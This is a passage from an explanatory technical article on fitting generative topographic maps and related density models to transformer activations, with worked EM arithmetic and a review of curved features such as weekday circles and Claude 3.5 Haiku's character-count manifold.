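# Generative topographic maps and related density models for finding structure in neural network activations

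## What does a density model of activations claim?

A generative topographic map (GTM) is a density model, meaning that it assigns a probability density to every possible data point. It fits a smooth, low-dimensional grid to high-dimensional data and describes how the data scatter around that grid. Bishop, Svensén and Williams (1997), in *GTM*, presented it as a non-linear relative of factor analysis, an older technique that explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities. People usually use GTMs to draw maps of data that vary continuously.

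Nobody appears to have published a GTM fitted to the internal states of a transformer, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether a GTM would be worth fitting depends on what those states look like and what it means to model their density.

### Activations as points in space

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Inside a transformer, each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on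 the inner workings of neural networks, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ adds from other positions in the text, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. An activation is the value of $h_\ell$ at one layer for one token.

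Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a list of 2,048 numbers fixes a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, where distances and angles follow the same formulas. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. To build a data set, researchers run text through a model and store the activation at a chosen layer for each token. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with one billion tokens of web text and two of Meta's Llama models, whose streams have 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions. They used the middle layer and skipped only the marker that opens each document. The result is a cloud of a billion points, and a model that treats each point separately has no information about which word followed which.

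The axes of this space are arbitrary, at least in principle. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the network's weights, without changing the network's behaviour, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. The space also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them have to send their results through it. Many researchers think networks do this by superposition, storing more concepts than there are dimensions by adding their vectors together, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

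### The road and the readings

GPS readings from a car illustrate how a density model describes a cloud of data points. Newson and Krumm (2009), in *Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness*, recorded 7,531 noisy readings, one per second, on a drive of about 80 kilometres around Seattle. Each reading has two coordinates, but if the car keeps to one winding road, the distance it has covered along that road is almost enough to determine its position. That distance is a latent variable, an unobserved coordinate that generates each data point in the model. The road is a manifold, a shape that looks flat (here, straight) up close, and its intrinsic dimension is one however much it winds.

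The readings miss the road because GPS makes errors. Newson and Krumm treated those errors as Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve in which small misses are common and large ones rare. For a reading at distance $d$ from the nearest point of a road, they used

$$p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of a miss. They knew that GPS errors are "not strictly Gaussian" and found that the assumption worked anyway. That is encouraging only up to a point, since their task was to pick the right road. A wrong noise model does more damage when the density itself is the result someone wants to use.

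Now imagine $K$ posts along the road, each at the centre of a round Gaussian cloud. Averaging the clouds gives a mixture:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid m_k,\ \sigma^2 I\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the position of post $k$, and $\sigma^2 I$ means the noise is isotropic, with the same variance in every direction. The density $p(x)$ is a probability per unit of area, high along the road and low in the fields beside it. It must add up to one over the whole map, so raising it in one place means lowering it somewhere else. Multiplying the densities of all the readings gives the likelihood of the data set. We fit the model by moving the posts and adjusting $\sigma$ until the likelihood is as high as possible.

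The same formula can be used to infer the car's position from a reading. Suppose a reading near a hairpin bend lies 5 metres from a post on the outward leg and 10 metres from a post on the return leg, and $\sigma$ is 5 metres. The two clouds contribute in the proportion $e^{-0.5}$ to $e^{-2}$, or 0.607 to 0.135. If every other post is far away, the probability that the car was on the outward leg is about 82%. This is a posterior probability over the latent variable, usually called a responsibility in a GTM. Newson and Krumm resolved such doubtful cases by using the sequence of readings, because a car cannot jump between roads, but a model that takes activations one at a time has no sequence to use.

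Fitting a GTM is also harder because the model has to infer the road from the readings, whereas Newson and Krumm had a road map. The readings have thousands of dimensions, and the road is usually a two-dimensional sheet instead of a line. The GTM keeps this sheet smooth by making its points move together instead of independently. Fitting a GTM to activations therefore amounts to claiming that a few hidden coordinates determine where an activation lies, up to random scatter that is equally strong in all directions.

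### What the established tools give

Researchers already have several ways of looking at such clouds. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the data onto the line, plane or larger flat space that keeps as much of their variance as possible. It is quick and easy to interpret, but a plane can leave out most of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The best plane kept 6.6% of the variance, and the resulting plot was blurry.

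UMAP, a popular alternative to projection, arranges the points on a page so that neighbours in the original space remain neighbours. On the same paragraphs, it produced clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. However, distances between clusters have no dependable meaning, and there is no straightforward way to add a new point to a finished plot. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using these plots to find hypotheses and testing them by other means.

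The reviewers found that methods designed to reveal continuous shapes produced pictures of the Wikipedia data that were hard to interpret. Their explanation is that the data probably had no prominent continuous manifold. The vectors represent whole paragraphs, so this is only indirect evidence about residual-stream activations. But it is a reason to doubt that a broad sample of text will lie near a single smooth sheet, as a GTM assumes.

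Activation atlases add images to this kind of layout. Researchers took one activation from each of a million photographs in an image-recognition network, arranged the activations in two dimensions, averaged those that were close together and generated an image showing what each average represents. The atlases exposed some odd mistakes. In one network, the same detector responded to the red stitching of a baseball and the teeth and mouth of a shark, and pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale could change the network's classification to "great white shark". But a smooth path across an atlas is not necessarily smooth in the original space, and atlases of two slightly different networks are not comparable.

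Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the activation apart instead of drawing it. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary $D$. Training adjusts the dictionary and the coefficients $z$ to make

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

small. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many directions at once. According to Barez and colleagues, the directions found this way are often much easier to interpret than single neurons. An ordinary SAE gives no density, however. It can list the directions present in an activation, but it does not give the probability of that combination.

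### What a density adds

A GTM can be compared directly with the probabilistic version of PCA, since both assign a density to activations. Probabilistic PCA assumes continuous latent variables, a linear map from them into the data space, and equally strong noise in every dimension. Under these assumptions, the best-fitting latent variables are the principal components. A GTM keeps the equal noise but allows the map to curve. An analyst can fit both models to the same activations and check which gives held-out activations the higher density. If the GTM does no better than a linear model with the same number of latent dimensions, there is little reason to trust the curves in its plot. Two UMAP plots can't be compared this way. Both models must use the same coordinates for the comparison to be fair, because density is probability per unit of volume and changes when the data are rescaled. A higher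 density for the GTM shows that a curve describes the activations well, but it doesn't show that the network uses that curve.

A density model can also flag unusual activations, which is useful in steering, where researchers change a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. Strong edits tend to push activations away from the region where natural ones lie, and the text then deteriorates. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model steered towards scientific testing methods kept repeating "the determination of the method". Researchers could use low density as a warning sign of this, but it would also flag ordinary inputs that happen to be rare.

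Luo and colleagues object that PCA and SAEs rely on strong assumptions about structure, and trained a large, flexible generative model to avoid such assumptions. Their objection applies at least as strongly to a GTM, but a GTM gives every activation a position on a map small enough for a person to read.

### Directions and curves

SAEs and much of steering rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. It owes much to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If the hypothesis holds for a concept with direction $\phi$, then adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to an activation strengthens the concept in the model's behaviour, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's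 Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak form has much support but is hard to refute, because a result for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. The result can also depend on how the concept is worded. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on Othello game records. Linear readouts identified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the researchers used the labels "my" and "your" instead.

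Curved concepts pose a different difficulty. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found concepts such as the days of the week laid out in a circle, and could change a model's output predictably by moving its activation around that circle. A point on a circle has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and its projection onto a direction at angle $\phi$ is $\cos(\theta-\phi)$. Over a full turn, the projection takes almost every value twice, so a single direction cannot identify the activation's position on the circle. Moving the activation in a straight line between opposite points does not work either, because the line passes through the middle of the circle, where the concept has no values.

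How far a circular feature contradicts the linear hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) defines it in a way that excludes curved concepts. Chris Olah, in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that the important properties are that features add together and that a feature's intensity corresponds to its length. A circle can satisfy both if each of its points is a separate direction, but then a concept no longer has only one direction. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) similarly describes an activation as a sum of points from many nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are straight rays.

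That picture is hard to capture with a single map. Two circles that vary independently add up to a doughnut-shaped surface, and ten add up to a ten-dimensional shape, so a model's activations could contain many simple curves without lying near a simple sheet as a whole. This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether activations, either all together or for a single concept, have curved structure that a few coordinates can describe. The second is whether a GTM can find such structure while assuming a single smooth sheet and equal noise in every direction.

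## How does a generative topographic map work?

Fitting a GTM adjusts a table of weights, which sets the shape of the sheet, and a single number, which sets how widely the data scatter around it. The analyst chooses everything else beforehand, including the size of the grid and how sharply the sheet can bend. One round of fitting on a tiny data set takes only a page of arithmetic.

### From a grid to a density

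Bishop and colleagues write a data point as $t$, a list of $D$ numbers, and use $x$ for a position in the latent space, which has $L$ dimensions. For a map on paper, $L$ is two. A function $y(x)$ takes each latent position to a point in the data space. A data point that comes from position $x$ then lies somewhere around $y(x)$, with Gaussian noise:

$$p(t \mid x) = \left(\frac{\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert y(x) - t\rVert^2\right)$$

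The noise variance is $1/\beta$, which corresponds to $\sigma^2$ in the GPS example, so a large $\beta$ means that the data lie close to the sheet. The model includes noise because real data never lie exactly on a sheet, and without noise it would give them a density of zero.

Nobody observes $x$, so the density of $t$ has to be an average over all the positions it could have come from. When $y(x)$ is linear and the latent positions follow a Gaussian, this average has an exact formula and the model is probabilistic PCA. If each measurement also has its own noise level, de Bodt and colleagues note, the same model becomes factor analysis. When $y(x)$ curves, the average is an integral that generally has no exact solution. Bishop and colleagues get around this by letting $x$ take only $K$ values, the nodes of a regular grid, all equally likely. The integral becomes a sum:

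$$p(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(t \mid x_k)$$

This is the same mixture of round clouds as the posts along the road, with $y(x_k)$ as the position of post $k$. For $N$ data points, the quantity to maximise is the log likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(W,\beta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln\!\left\{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(t_n \mid x_k)\right\}$$

In an ordinary Gaussian mixture, each centre can go wherever the data pull it. In a GTM, all the centres depend on one formula:

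$$y(x) = W\phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of $M$ fixed basis functions of latent position, and $W$ is a $D \times M$ matrix of weights. Most of the basis functions are Gaussian bumps, spread over the latent space on a coarser grid than the nodes. Svensén's (1998) doctoral thesis, also titled *GTM*, adds a constant and one linear function for each latent dimension to model the sheet's position and tilt. Each bump pushes the sheet in the data-space direction given by its column of $W$. Changing that column moves all the nodes under the bump together, which keeps the sheet smooth.

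Because $y(x)$ is continuous, latent positions that are close enough together always map to nearby points in the data space. But nearby points in the data space can have distant latent positions, because the sheet can fold back on itself and place nodes from opposite ends of the grid side by side. Svensén points out that a GTM may fail to reveal an ordering that exists in the data.

Wider bumps overlap more, which makes the sheet stiffer and less able to crumple. In their experiments, Bishop and colleagues set the width parameter to twice the distance between neighbouring bumps. The number of nodes matters less. Extra nodes sample the same sheet more finely, which adds computing time but gives the model no more freedom to overfit, meaning to fit accidents of one particular sample. Having too few nodes is a bigger problem, because the centres then become nearly independent and the smoothness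 is lost.

A typical map has a 20-by-20 grid of nodes and 84 basis functions: 81 bumps, two linear functions and a constant. If each data point has 12 measurements, $W$ has 1,008 entries. An ordinary mixture with 400 free centres would need 4,800 coordinates to specify them.

### Fitting by turns

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between two problems, using the latest answer to one to solve the other. The first is to work out which node probably generated each data point, which is easy given $W$ and $\beta$. The second is to find $W$, which would be an ordinary regression if the analyst knew which node had generated each point.

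The first half of each round, the E-step, computes the responsibility of every node $k$ for every data point $n$:

$$R_{kn} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert y(x_k) - t_n\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert y(x_j) - t_n\rVert^2\right)}$$

The responsibilities for a data point add up to 1. This calculation gave the 82% probability that the car was on the outward leg of the hairpin.

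The second half, the M-step, moves the sheet. Let $g_k$ be the total responsibility of node $k$ over all the data, and let $\mu_k$ be the average of the data points, weighted by that node's responsibilities. The new $W$ is the one that makes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\,\lVert W\phi(x_k) - \mu_k\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. Each node has a target, $\mu_k$, and the nodes with the most responsibility pull hardest. In an ordinary mixture, every centre would jump straight to its target. Here the sheet goes as near to all the targets as its stiffness allows. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a set of linear equations:

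$$\Phi^{\mathsf T} G\,\Phi\, W^{\mathsf T} = \Phi^{\mathsf T} R\, T$$

Row $k$ of $\Phi$ holds the values of the basis functions at node $k$. $G$ is a diagonal matrix of the totals $g_k$, $R$ holds the responsibilities, and each row of $T$ is a data point. A computer can solve these equations directly, which is the main reason for making $y(x)$ a weighted sum of fixed functions. If a neural network replaced $W\phi(x)$, every M-step would need an iterative search.

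The new noise variance is then the average squared distance between data points and centres, weighted by responsibility and spread over the $D$ dimensions:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{kn}\,\lVert W\phi(x_k) - t_n\rVert^2$$

An analyst who wants a smoother sheet can add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. It corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the entries of $W$ with variance $1/\alpha$, and it changes the equations only slightly:

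$$\left(\Phi^{\mathsf T} G\,\Phi + \frac{\alpha}{\beta} I\right) W^{\mathsf T} = \Phi^{\mathsf T} R\, T$$

Each round raises the log likelihood, minus the penalty if there is one, until it reaches a maximum, usually after a few tens of rounds. The maximum may be only a local one, so the starting point matters. Bishop and colleagues choose the initial $W$ so that the nodes lie on the plane of the first two principal components. They set the initial noise variance to the larger of the variance along the third component and the square of half the distance between neighbouring nodes. This makes the noise wide enough to reach data off the plane and between the nodes.

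The responsibilities take up a lot of memory. With 400 nodes and the billion activations that Luo and colleagues collected, $R$ would have 400 billion entries. Svensén suggests adding up $RT$ and $G$ piece by piece and letting the update of $\beta$ lag one round behind, which gives up the convergence guarantee. The lag is unnecessary, because expanding the square in the formula for $1/\beta$ shows that $1/\beta$ depends on the data only through $RT$, $G$ and the sum of the squared lengths of the data points. A program can add each batch's contribution to these totals and then discard the batch. For activations with 2,048 dimensions, one round would take roughly $8 \times 10^{14}$ multiplications, which is little compared with training a language model.

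### One round by hand

Suppose a latent line has three nodes, at $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and two basis functions, $1$ and $x$. The data are the three corners of a triangle, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The centres start at $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and $\beta$ starts at $1$.

The data point $(-1,0)$ has squared distances of 0, 1 and 4 from the three centres. The exponentials are $e^{0} = 1$, $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and $e^{-2} = 0.135$, which add up to 1.742. Dividing each by this total gives responsibilities of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. For $(0,1)$, the squared distances are 2, 1 and 2, and the exponentials are 0.368, 0.607 and 0.368. The remaining point is a mirror image of the first.

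| Data point | Node $-1$ | Node $0$ | Node $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,0)$ | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.078 | 0.348 | 0.574 |
| Total, $g_k$ | 0.926 | 1.148 | 0.926 |

The totals go into the left-hand side of the linear equations. The entry for the constant function is $0.926 + 1.148 + 0.926 = 3$, and the entry for $x$ is $0.926 \times (-1)^2 + 0.926 \times 1^2 = 1.852$. The entries that would link the two functions cancel out because the example is symmetrical. On the right-hand side, the row for the constant is the sum of the data points, $(0,1)$. In the row for $x$, the responsibilities place the point $(-1,0)$ at an average latent position of $0.078 - 0.574 = -0.496$, and they place $(1,0)$ at $0.496$. Multiplying each data point by its average position and adding gives $(0.993, 0)$, so the equations are

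$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.852 \end{pmatrix} W^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.993 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for the constant are $(0, 0.333)$ and those for $x$ are $(0.536, 0)$. The new centres are therefore about $(-0.54, 0.33)$, $(0, 0.33)$ and $(0.54, 0.33)$.

The noise update uses the squared distances from each point to the new centres. For $(-1,0)$ these are 0.326, 1.111 and 2.471, and weighting them by the responsibilities in the table gives $0.187 + 0.387 + 0.192 = 0.766$. The point $(1,0)$ contributes the same amount and $(0,1)$ contributes 0.602, for a total of 2.134. There are three points with two dimensions each, so $1/\beta = 2.134/6 = 0.356$ and $\beta$ rises from 1 to about 2.8. The log likelihood of the three points rises from $-7.41$ to $-5.76$.

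The line has moved up to the average height of the data and become shorter. It shrank because the initial noise was so wide that every node shared responsibility for every point, which drew all the targets towards the middle. The narrower noise makes the next set of responsibilities sharper, and the outer centres move back out to about $\pm 0.66$.

The centres will stay on a straight line in every later round, because a weighted sum of $1$ and $x$ can only give a straight line. With $x^2$ as a third basis function, the first round would put the centres at about $(-0.54, 0.30)$, $(0, 0.39)$ and $(0.54, 0.30)$, and the line would begin to bend towards the top of the triangle. But with three basis functions for three nodes, each centre can move independently. The model could then put a centre on each data point and shrink the noise towards zero, which would raise the likelihood without limit,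 but the analyst would learn nothing from the fit.

### Reading the finished map

After the model is fitted, the responsibilities show where each data point belongs on the grid. Plotting thousands of points requires a single position for each, and Bishop and colleagues suggest using either the posterior mean, which is the average of the node positions weighted by responsibility, or the posterior mode, which is the node with the highest responsibility.

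The mean moves smoothly between nodes, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose the car at the hairpin is either 2 kilometres along the road, with a probability of 82%, or 3 kilometres along it on the return leg. The mean is 2.18 kilometres, where the car almost certainly isn't. The mode is 2 kilometres, which leaves out the 18% chance that the car is on the return leg. Plotting both, with a line joining each pair, makes such cases visible, although a gap between mean and mode does not always indicate two candidates. In the first round of the worked example, the point $(-1,0)$ has a mean of about $-0.5$ and a mode of $-1$ because the line has no nodes further to the left.

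Distances on the map need care as well. All nodes have equal weight, so the fit tends to crowd many of them into regions where data are dense and stretch the sheet across regions where data are sparse. Two well-separated clusters can then look like one even spread. The remedy is the magnification factor, the ratio between a tiny area on the sheet and the corresponding area on the map. For a two-dimensional map it is

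$$\frac{dA'}{dA} = \sqrt{\left\lVert\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1}\right\rVert^2 \left\lVert\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2}\right\rVert^2 - \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2}\right)^2}$$

The derivatives follow from $W$ and the basis functions, so the analyst can compute the factor anywhere on the map and shade the plot by its value. Bishop, Svensén and Williams, in *Magnification Factors for the GTM Algorithm* (1997), tried this on 400 points from two separate Gaussian clusters. The points covered the map almost evenly, but the shading showed a dark band of heavy stretching at the gap between the clusters.

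Bishop and colleagues also used body measurements of 200 rock crabs, 50 of each sex from two species. After they removed the effect of overall size, the species formed two clusters with a strongly stretched region between them, and the sexes partially separated within each cluster. Distortion can leave area unchanged, as when a two-by-two square becomes a one-by-four strip, so they also drew small ellipses across the map to show the direction of the stretching.

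The analyst can therefore measure the length of a path across the sheet in the units of the original data, which isn't possible with UMAP. The accuracy of the measurement depends on how well the sheet fits the data, and Svensén found the shading hard to interpret when the sheet had folded into a complicated shape.

### The oil pipeline

The main test in the original work used simulated measurements from a pipeline carrying oil, water and gas. Six pairs of gamma-ray beams cross the pipe, and how much intensity each beam loses depends on how much oil and water it passes through. This gives 12 measurements per data point. The 1,000 points came in equal proportions from three types of flow: a homogeneous mixture, rings of one substance around another, and flat layers.

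Apart from noise, the measurements within each type of flow depend only on the fractions of oil and water, so two dimensions suit the data. However, Svensén explains that the three types have different shapes, which makes the data a poor match for a single two-dimensional map. The points from homogeneous flows lie close to a plane, and those from ring-shaped flows lie on a curved sheet. The points from layered flows fall on several disconnected sheets, because a vertical beam switches abruptly from passing through oil to passing through water as the layers rise and fall.

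Svensén's version of the experiment used the 20-by-20 grid and 84 basis functions described above, with a mild ridge penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 40 rounds of EM. The map separated the three types of flow better than PCA did, and the layered flows formed several distinct clusters. For some points the mean and the mode were far apart, which Svensén attributes to the model covering several separate sheets with a single elastic one.

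The evidence is fairly weak by current standards. The researchers judged the separation by eye and gave no score for it, and the data had 12 dimensions instead of thousands. But the experiment shows that a GTM can recover real structure from data that violate one of its assumptions, and that the resulting damage is visible.

### What the GTM fixed

Bishop and colleagues designed the GTM to replace the self-organizing map (SOM), which Kohonen introduced in 1982. A SOM also arranges a grid of nodes in the data space, but without a probability model. In each round, the batch version assigns every data point to its nearest node. It then moves each node to a weighted average of the data, giving the most weight to points assigned to that node and its neighbours on the grid. The neighbourhood starts wide and shrinks on a schedule that the user has to choose.

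The original SOM had been very successful in practice, but Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten proved in 1992 that it does not maximise or minimise any overall objective. It is not guaranteed to converge, and there is no common measure for comparing runs with different settings. The GTM's objective is the log likelihood, and EM is guaranteed to converge to a local maximum of it. The GTM also doesn't need a hand-designed shrinking schedule, because the responsibilities for a data point spread over a large patch of the grid early in the fit, and the patch contracts as the sheet approaches the data and $\beta$ rises.

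The main benefit of the map for modelling activations is its probability density, which lets researchers compare models on held-out data. The density also gives a principled way to handle missing measurements, since the model can compute responsibilities from the measurements that are present.

The GTM had no clear speed advantage over the SOM. Bishop and colleagues ran both methods on the pipeline data until the picture stopped visibly changing. The GTM took 1,058 seconds for 40 passes, a batch SOM with a smooth, Gaussian neighbourhood took 1,011 seconds for 25, and a SOM with a simple cut-off neighbourhood took 305 seconds. In another comparison, with 25 passes for each method, the GTM took 644 seconds, the Gaussian SOM 1,116 and the cut-off version 355. Both methods spend much of their computation measuring the distance from every data point to every centre.

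The 1996 comparison concluded that the GTM had superseded the SOM. Svensén's thesis is more cautious. It concedes that the two methods typically produce very similar pictures, and that the GTM's results vary as much with the choice of basis functions as the SOM's do with the neighbourhood. Unlike the SOM, however, the GTM has a likelihood, which gives an analyst a reason to prefer one choice over another.

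### What the model takes for granted

Three of the model's assumptions matter for activations: the noise is Gaussian and isotropic; the data lie around one smooth, connected sheet; and a few latent dimensions account for the structure.

The assumption about noise becomes more demanding as the number of dimensions grows. With 84 basis functions, one of them constant, the sheet can bend in at most 83 dimensions of the data space. In a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, the model treats all variation in the remaining dimensions, at least 1,965 of them, as noise of the same strength. The number of dimensions also affects the responsibilities. Suppose that a data point's squared distances from two nodes are both close to $D/\beta$, the typical value under the model, and differ by 1% of that value. The ratio of the two responsibilities is then $e^{0.005D}$. For the 12 pipeline measurements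 it is 1.06, so the two nodes have nearly equal responsibility. For 2,048 dimensions it is about 28,000, so the nearer node has almost all the responsibility relative to the other. Such a large ratio is justified if the errors in all 2,048 dimensions really are independent. If a few common causes move many coordinates at once, the model counts the same evidence many times. Some variants model the noise differently, such as the one in *1-DREAM* (2025), which aligns the noise with the manifold.

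Because $y(x)$ is continuous and the nodes have equal weights, a GTM fits a single sheet that can stretch across a gap in the data but cannot tear. Svensén tested this on 1,000 points from two elongated clusters in a plane. A stiff sheet, with a 2-by-2 grid of bumps, reached a log likelihood of $-2{,}358$ on 1,000 new points. A more flexible one, with a 5-by-5 grid, reached $-2{,}087$, which is much better, but only by curling up and folding, which made its map harder to interpret. Held-out likelihood alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a GTM's map is useful. Svensén concludes that the method suits moderately curved data of roughly rectangular shape, and mentions mixtures of several GTMs as an alternative. *NFMap* (2026), which presents a newer mapping method descended from the GTM, rates the GTM as strong on global structure but notes that the basis functions limit its flexibility.

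Two latent dimensions are enough for a picture, but if more than two hidden quantities affect the data, the model must treat the extra ones as noise or fold the sheet to fit them. Adding latent dimensions makes the grid grow exponentially. At 20 nodes per dimension, two dimensions need 400 nodes and four need 160,000. In *Developments of the generative topographic mapping*, Bishop, Svensén and Williams (1998) partly avoid this growth with semi-linear models, which keep a small curved grid and let the data vary along additional straight directions.

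## What curved structures have been found inside language models?

Researchers have found a number of curves and sheets in activations, mainly for quantities with a natural order, such as dates, counts and numbers.

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles representing the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. These were among the first curved structures found in language models. The researchers then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers, setting the activation's position on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with an average changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from another problem. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

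### Counting the characters in a line

The most thorough study of a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will end. Much of the text that language models train on, such as source code and old emails, has lines of a fixed width. To predict the end of a line, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. The model has to compute these from tokens, which carry no character counts.

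The researchers took varied prose and replaced all the line breaks with new ones at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, always breaking at the last word boundary that fit. Because they had placed the breaks themselves, they knew the exact character count at every token. Haiku adapts to every width, and by the third line it predicts the breaks with high probability.

They grouped the tokens by count, from 1 to 150, and averaged the layer-2 activations in each group. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance in the 150 mean vectors. Within those six dimensions, the means form a single twisting one-dimensional curve, which looks like a helix in the first three.

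Ten of the 10 million features in a dictionary learned by a relative of the SAE follow the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the count rises. The ranges overlap, so most counts activate two features. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone reproduces the curve closely, with mild kinks near the features. The result resembles a one-dimensional GTM with ten nodes, although the dictionary method has no built-in preference for smooth curves.

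Activations for individual tokens are more scattered than the means. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from an activation, to pick the right count out of 150. The probes had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters, which the researchers take as a sign of noise in the representation itself.

Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses the curve. In an ablation, the researchers erased the leading dimensions of the curve from the activations in one early layer. This had a large effect on Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a patching experiment, they used a text with lines of up to 50 characters, in which the current line had reached 42 and the natural next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needed ten more. They then replaced each activation $a$ with

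$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean vector for a count of $c$. Changing $c$ changed whether Haiku predicted a line break, and it was enough to make the swap within the six dimensions.

The bends help Haiku compare the count with the line width, which lies on a separate curve. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. An attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, rotates the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head responds most strongly when the line is nearly full. This head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values.

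### Why the curve ripples

Haiku stores the count along a curve, but a linear readout after layer 1 accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that it uses a straight line. A line looks simpler, but neighbouring counts need a minimum gap $\delta$ to stand out from the noise, so 150 counts on a line need a length of at least $149\delta$. The vectors at the far end would be very long. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before most computations, which shrinks differences in length. Finally, a head can rotate a curve to align it with another at an offset, but it can only stretch or shift a line.

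The opposite solution gives each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This keeps the counts apart but uses 150 dimensions to represent one number. It also makes 41 as different from 42 as from 142, so a small error in counting would produce an unrelated direction.

The rippled curve is a compromise between exact similarities and few dimensions, which Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with a toy example. Suppose many vectors form a ring, each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Arranging them exactly takes many dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions has errors with a regular pattern: similarity to a given vector falls below zero, rises above it and falls again with distance along the ring. This pattern appears as ripples. Haiku's mean vectors show the same alternation. Ripples also formed in a simulation in which 100 points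 on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. Packing vectors into few dimensions is therefore enough to produce the shape, though a toy example can't show that Haiku learned it for this reason.

The ripples also limit how stiff a GTM can be. If the basis functions are much wider than a ripple, the fitted curve will cut across it, and the difference will go into the model's noise term.

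### From word statistics to circles

A second explanation starts with the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that circles and rippled curves follow from how often words appear together. Their proof applies to word embeddings, which are older, simpler models that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur near each other.

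Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Up to a small approximation, a word embedding model learns from the table

$$M_{ij} = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

whose entries are positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance. The embeddings come from the table's eigenvectors, which are the vectors that it rescales without changing their direction. A word's coordinate along each principal component is its entry in an eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the rescaling factor.

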